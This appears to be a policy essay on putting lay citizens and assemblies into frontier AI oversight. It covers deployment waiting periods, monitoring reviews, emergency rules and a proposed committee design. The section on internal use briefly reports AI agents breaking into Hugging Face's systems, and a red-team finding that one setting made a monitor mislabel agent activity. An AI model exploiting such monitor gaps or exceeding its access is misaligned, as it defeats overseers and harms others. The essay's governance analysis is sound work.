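If a committee waits until a model is ready before deciding how much dangerous help the model may give a novice, the committee will face a company with a launch date and a lot of money at stake. An assembly could settle the question months earlier, using general descriptions of what models can do. Xiyue cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as a precedent. Its members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while debating who should bear the burden.

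Assemblies can be quick. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. It then chose a representative group of 447 people and seated them at tables of ten. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, who helped run the project, says an idea went forward only if its proposer convinced the other nine people at the table. Tang also says that more than 85% of the members were happy with the final package, that the rest could live with it, and that a law regulated the advertisements two months later. According to official figures, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025, though the fall may have had other causes. The subject was also easier than AI risk, because hardly anyone wants to keep fraudulent advertisements.

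Specialists would still have to turn an assembly's answer into tests. If members decided that a model must not let a novice do something dangerous that he couldn't do with a search engine, specialists would need to compare novices using each and decide how big a difference counts. Trained representatives could then check that the technical rule still matched what the assembly intended.

Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed a global assembly alongside local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). By August 2026, Landemore feared there might not be time to hold one first. She suggested starting with an online consultation through the AI companies' chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions with each other, and local, national and global assemblies could later amend or replace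 it.

Landemore acknowledges problems with using the chatbots. The Economist compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The companies would also control the software that summarised what the public wanted from them.

### A witness to a slowdown

Acceptable risk depends partly on how fast AI develops. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, and Elon Musk agreed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that companies keep racing anyway because none can be sure its rivals would slow down too. The American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

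They compare this to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so he leaves only if he expects someone else to leave.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two companies, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from slowing down itself, which is better than racing if *p* is above 60%. Reliable inspections could raise *p* above that level without anyone forcing either company to slow down.

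Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators with employee-level access could verify, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

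An assembly can't inspect a data centre, so it would also need evaluators. It could make the evaluators more credible by choosing them and setting the thresholds they apply. It is harder to see why the US or Chinese government would trust the assembly's judgment on national security, especially if each suspected the other of influencing its own citizens in the assembly.

The argument also depends on what a lead is worth. Suppose racing were worth 12 to a company if its rival slowed down and 6 if its rival also raced. Each company would then do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang believe that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the race might ruin everyone, including the winner. Some officials seem to disagree. Austin quotes one at the Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this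 SI race absolutely," where SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.

The nurse could be a witness on a much smaller scale by confirming that one company had kept its own promises, though probably nobody in Beijing would rely on her word.

### Approving a particular release

Frontier companies can release new models within weeks of one another, and a citizens' assembly can't meet for each one. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several juries chosen by lot, including one for safety review, that could reconvene quickly. But it also proposes an open ledger of every hearing, and no company would discuss its unpublished test results on the public record. Jurors would also have to take time off work each time they met. A representative who already works on the subject part-time, under a secrecy agreement, is better suited to reviewing these releases.

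The lay representative would still need time to read. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before a company may use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start when the company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact version of the model. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only during long tasks, take longer to find. It would apply to a model substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait.

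annawang designed the wait for testing, but a committee could use it as well. Ten days would be too short. A nurse working half-time would have about 28 hours in that period, and reading something as long as Anthropic's 186-page risk report at 15 pages an hour would take 12 of them. That would be manageable if the results were ready on the first day, but the testers would need most of the ten days to produce them. A 30-day wait could give the testers three weeks and the committee nine days.

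The hash would also let the auditor check that the version the company released was the one it had tested, which the nurse couldn't do alone. But any further training changes the hash, so the committee would need a rule about which changes were too small to require a new review.

Limiting reviews to substantially more capable models would keep the workload reasonable. If a company produced such a model every two months, the nurse would have six major reviews a year. She could also ask for the results of any government tests. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

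### Reviewing use inside the company

A company may use a model internally for weeks before releasing it, and much of the danger depends on how well the company monitors it. Judging that monitoring is the hardest of the five tasks for a lay person. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first outside review of such monitoring, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting made the system mislabel the agents' activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

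Specialists have trouble with this work too. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want specialist evaluators to work inside the companies continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's Trust.

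A lay representative would be useful on the body that receives those concerns. She could read the uncut report, ask why the company hadn't acted on last quarter's recommendations, and object if it had removed a finding only because it was embarrassing. She could also help decide how much work to give AI agents when nobody has time to check all of it, which isn't a purely technical question. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already sets a similar timetable. It requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

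Charnock and colleagues cite precedents from nuclear plants, banks and meat production, which involve professional inspectors. These precedents show that companies can admit outsiders safely, but provide no evidence about lay members.

### Responding to an emergency

If a model is breaking into other companies' computers, somebody has to act before a committee can meet. Xiyue proposes agreeing on the limits beforehand. For instance, an assembly might recommend that a company's head of security can suspend any model immediately, but that nobody can use an emergency to justify releasing an untested model to the public.

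annawang's proposal includes an exception of this sort. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained another that could counter it, the auditor could allow early use of that one model for that one incident. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission. The nurse could take part in that later vote, when she would have time to ask whether the emergency was real and whether the company had used the model for anything else.

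The limits should generally be looser for stopping a model than for using one, because the company can turn a suspended model back on. But suspension can also do harm. If hospitals relied on the model, for example, the people setting the limits would need to plan for its suspension.

### Judging afterwards whether the company kept the rules

Once a decision has taken effect, reviewers can spend months on it and compare the company's predictions with what happened. Some secrets matter less by then because the company has fixed the weakness an attacker could have used, but others, such as instructions for making a pathogen, remain dangerous indefinitely.

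Xiyue recommends an assembly for this task. Trained representatives could also do it, and could read more of the confidential record. But the nurse should not review a release she voted for, so lay members from another company's committee could review it instead. They could also write a public account of the case and give it to an assembly, which would then decide whether the company had acted acceptably.

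Austin argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and complains that recent American policy involved no legislative choice, transparent process or public vote. A lay seat would only partly meet these conditions. A single lay member, such as a nurse, can't represent a country. A committee that published its votes and reasons would be more transparent than the closed meetings Austin criticises. Accountability would require someone else, such as a regulator or a court, to act on a finding that the company had broken its rules.

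### Trade secrets, dangerous information and clearance

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A competitor could copy a training method, and a criminal could use a description of how testers defeated the safeguards.

Patients handle confidential material at the European Medicines Agency, and lay people do so in American courts. The FDA's patient representatives have at least two weeks to read their papers. Federal grand juries, which decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime, consist of 16 to 23 ordinary citizens who may serve for 18 months. A court can punish a member who reveals the proceedings. American trial jurors can see classified evidence without a security clearance, but they see the secrets of only one case. The nurse would see a company's secrets for years, so spies and competitors would have more reason to approach her.

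Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room and can read a bank's systems but not alter them. In patent lawsuits, reviewers read source code on secured computers and can't take copies away. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. The same rules could apply to the nurse, although she would need longer deadlines if she couldn't take documents home.

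To judge a biology test, a lay member would have to know how many people took part, roughly what the testers asked them to do, and how often they succeeded with and without the model. She wouldn't need the most dangerous details, such as the recipe. The auditor could read the withheld pages and tell the committee whether they changed the conclusion.

Requiring a government clearance would cause more trouble, because the checks can take months and would give the government a veto over who sat on the committee. An administration that wanted faster development could use that veto to exclude critics. A legally enforceable oath of secrecy would be enough for most of the evidence. A specialist with a clearance could read anything classified and describe its implications to the other members.

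### The case for leaving it to experts or elected officials

The best alternative to the nurse is probably a well-staffed regulator that answers to elected politicians. Its officials could work full-time, hold security clearances and read every report. Unlike the nurse, it would be accountable to voters, who could remove the politicians who set its rules. Adding anyone to a committee also brings some delay and some risk of a leak. Since lay members at the FDA vote much like the specialists, a company could reasonably ask what it would gain by accepting that delay and risk.

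This argument is convincing for emergencies and technical inspections. A nurse who insisted on understanding a security flaw before anyone repaired it would make things worse. If a country had to choose between a regulator with legal powers and lay seats without one, it should choose the regulator, because without it nobody could enforce the lay members' decisions.

The argument is weaker when the question is how much risk to accept. DemocracyNext, which supports choosing decision-makers by lot, argues that technology companies, experts and politicians can't settle such political questions alone. It suggests that deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. Politicians should still have the final say on general rules, but a regulator's staff may share their government's wish to win the AI race. Lay members with their own access to the evidence could object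 publicly when the regulator was too lenient. Such an objection could still matter, even though average votes at the FDA were similar.

Companies may instead worry that lay members would block everything. In a Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. But studying a particular case can change people's minds, and the Cambridge residents let the DNA research continue after hearing the evidence.

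### One workable seat

Suppose a regulator set up a nine-person committee to oversee one company, with three lay members, including the nurse. The committee would vote on the internal use and public release of substantially more capable models, and receive the quarterly reports on internal use. An assembly and the legislature would already have set the acceptable level of risk.

| Feature | Design | Supported or conjectural? |
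|---|---|---|
| Selection | The regulator writes to 20,000 random adults, excludes anyone with ties to AI companies, and draws lots among volunteers who pass the course | Partly supported: Snohomish County and Taiwan found members through random invitations, but for much shorter service |
| Training | Four paid months: one on reading studies and test results, two on old risk reports with planted errors, one observing the committee | Partly supported: educated volunteers in Hamburg learned to read trials in a week; the AI course is conjectural |
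| Term | One four-year term, half-time, with pay from a public levy and staggered starting dates | Conjectural |
| Documents | Full test results, the auditor's report, staff objections and incident records, in a secure room at least nine days before a vote | Partly supported: FDA representatives get full packages, but earlier |
| Staff | Two technical advisers chosen by the lay members, and a specialist who argues against approval | Partly supported: the Alaskan council hires its own scientists, and opposing advisers helped people in debate experiments on simpler questions |
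| Vote | Approval needs seven of the nine votes, so the lay members can block it together for 30 days; the regulator then decides | Conjectural, though German boards with half worker members suggest that larger blocs achieve more |
| Dissent | The committee publishes votes and reasons within a week; the auditor can remove only dangerous details and trade secrets | Conjectural: nobody has measured the effect of publishing dissent |

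Drawing lots among people who pass an exam is a compromise. The exam would exclude some people who left school early, making the members less representative, but the lottery would stop the regulator from picking agreeable candidates. The regulator could exclude fewer early school leavers by offering tutoring and by testing whether people can find the faults in a report rather than remember technical terms.

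The 30-day block is the most contentious feature. It is long enough to run a missing test, and together with the 30-day wait it could delay a model by two months. If only one company had such a committee, its rivals would gain up to two months on it each time, so the regulator would need to impose the same rule on every company.
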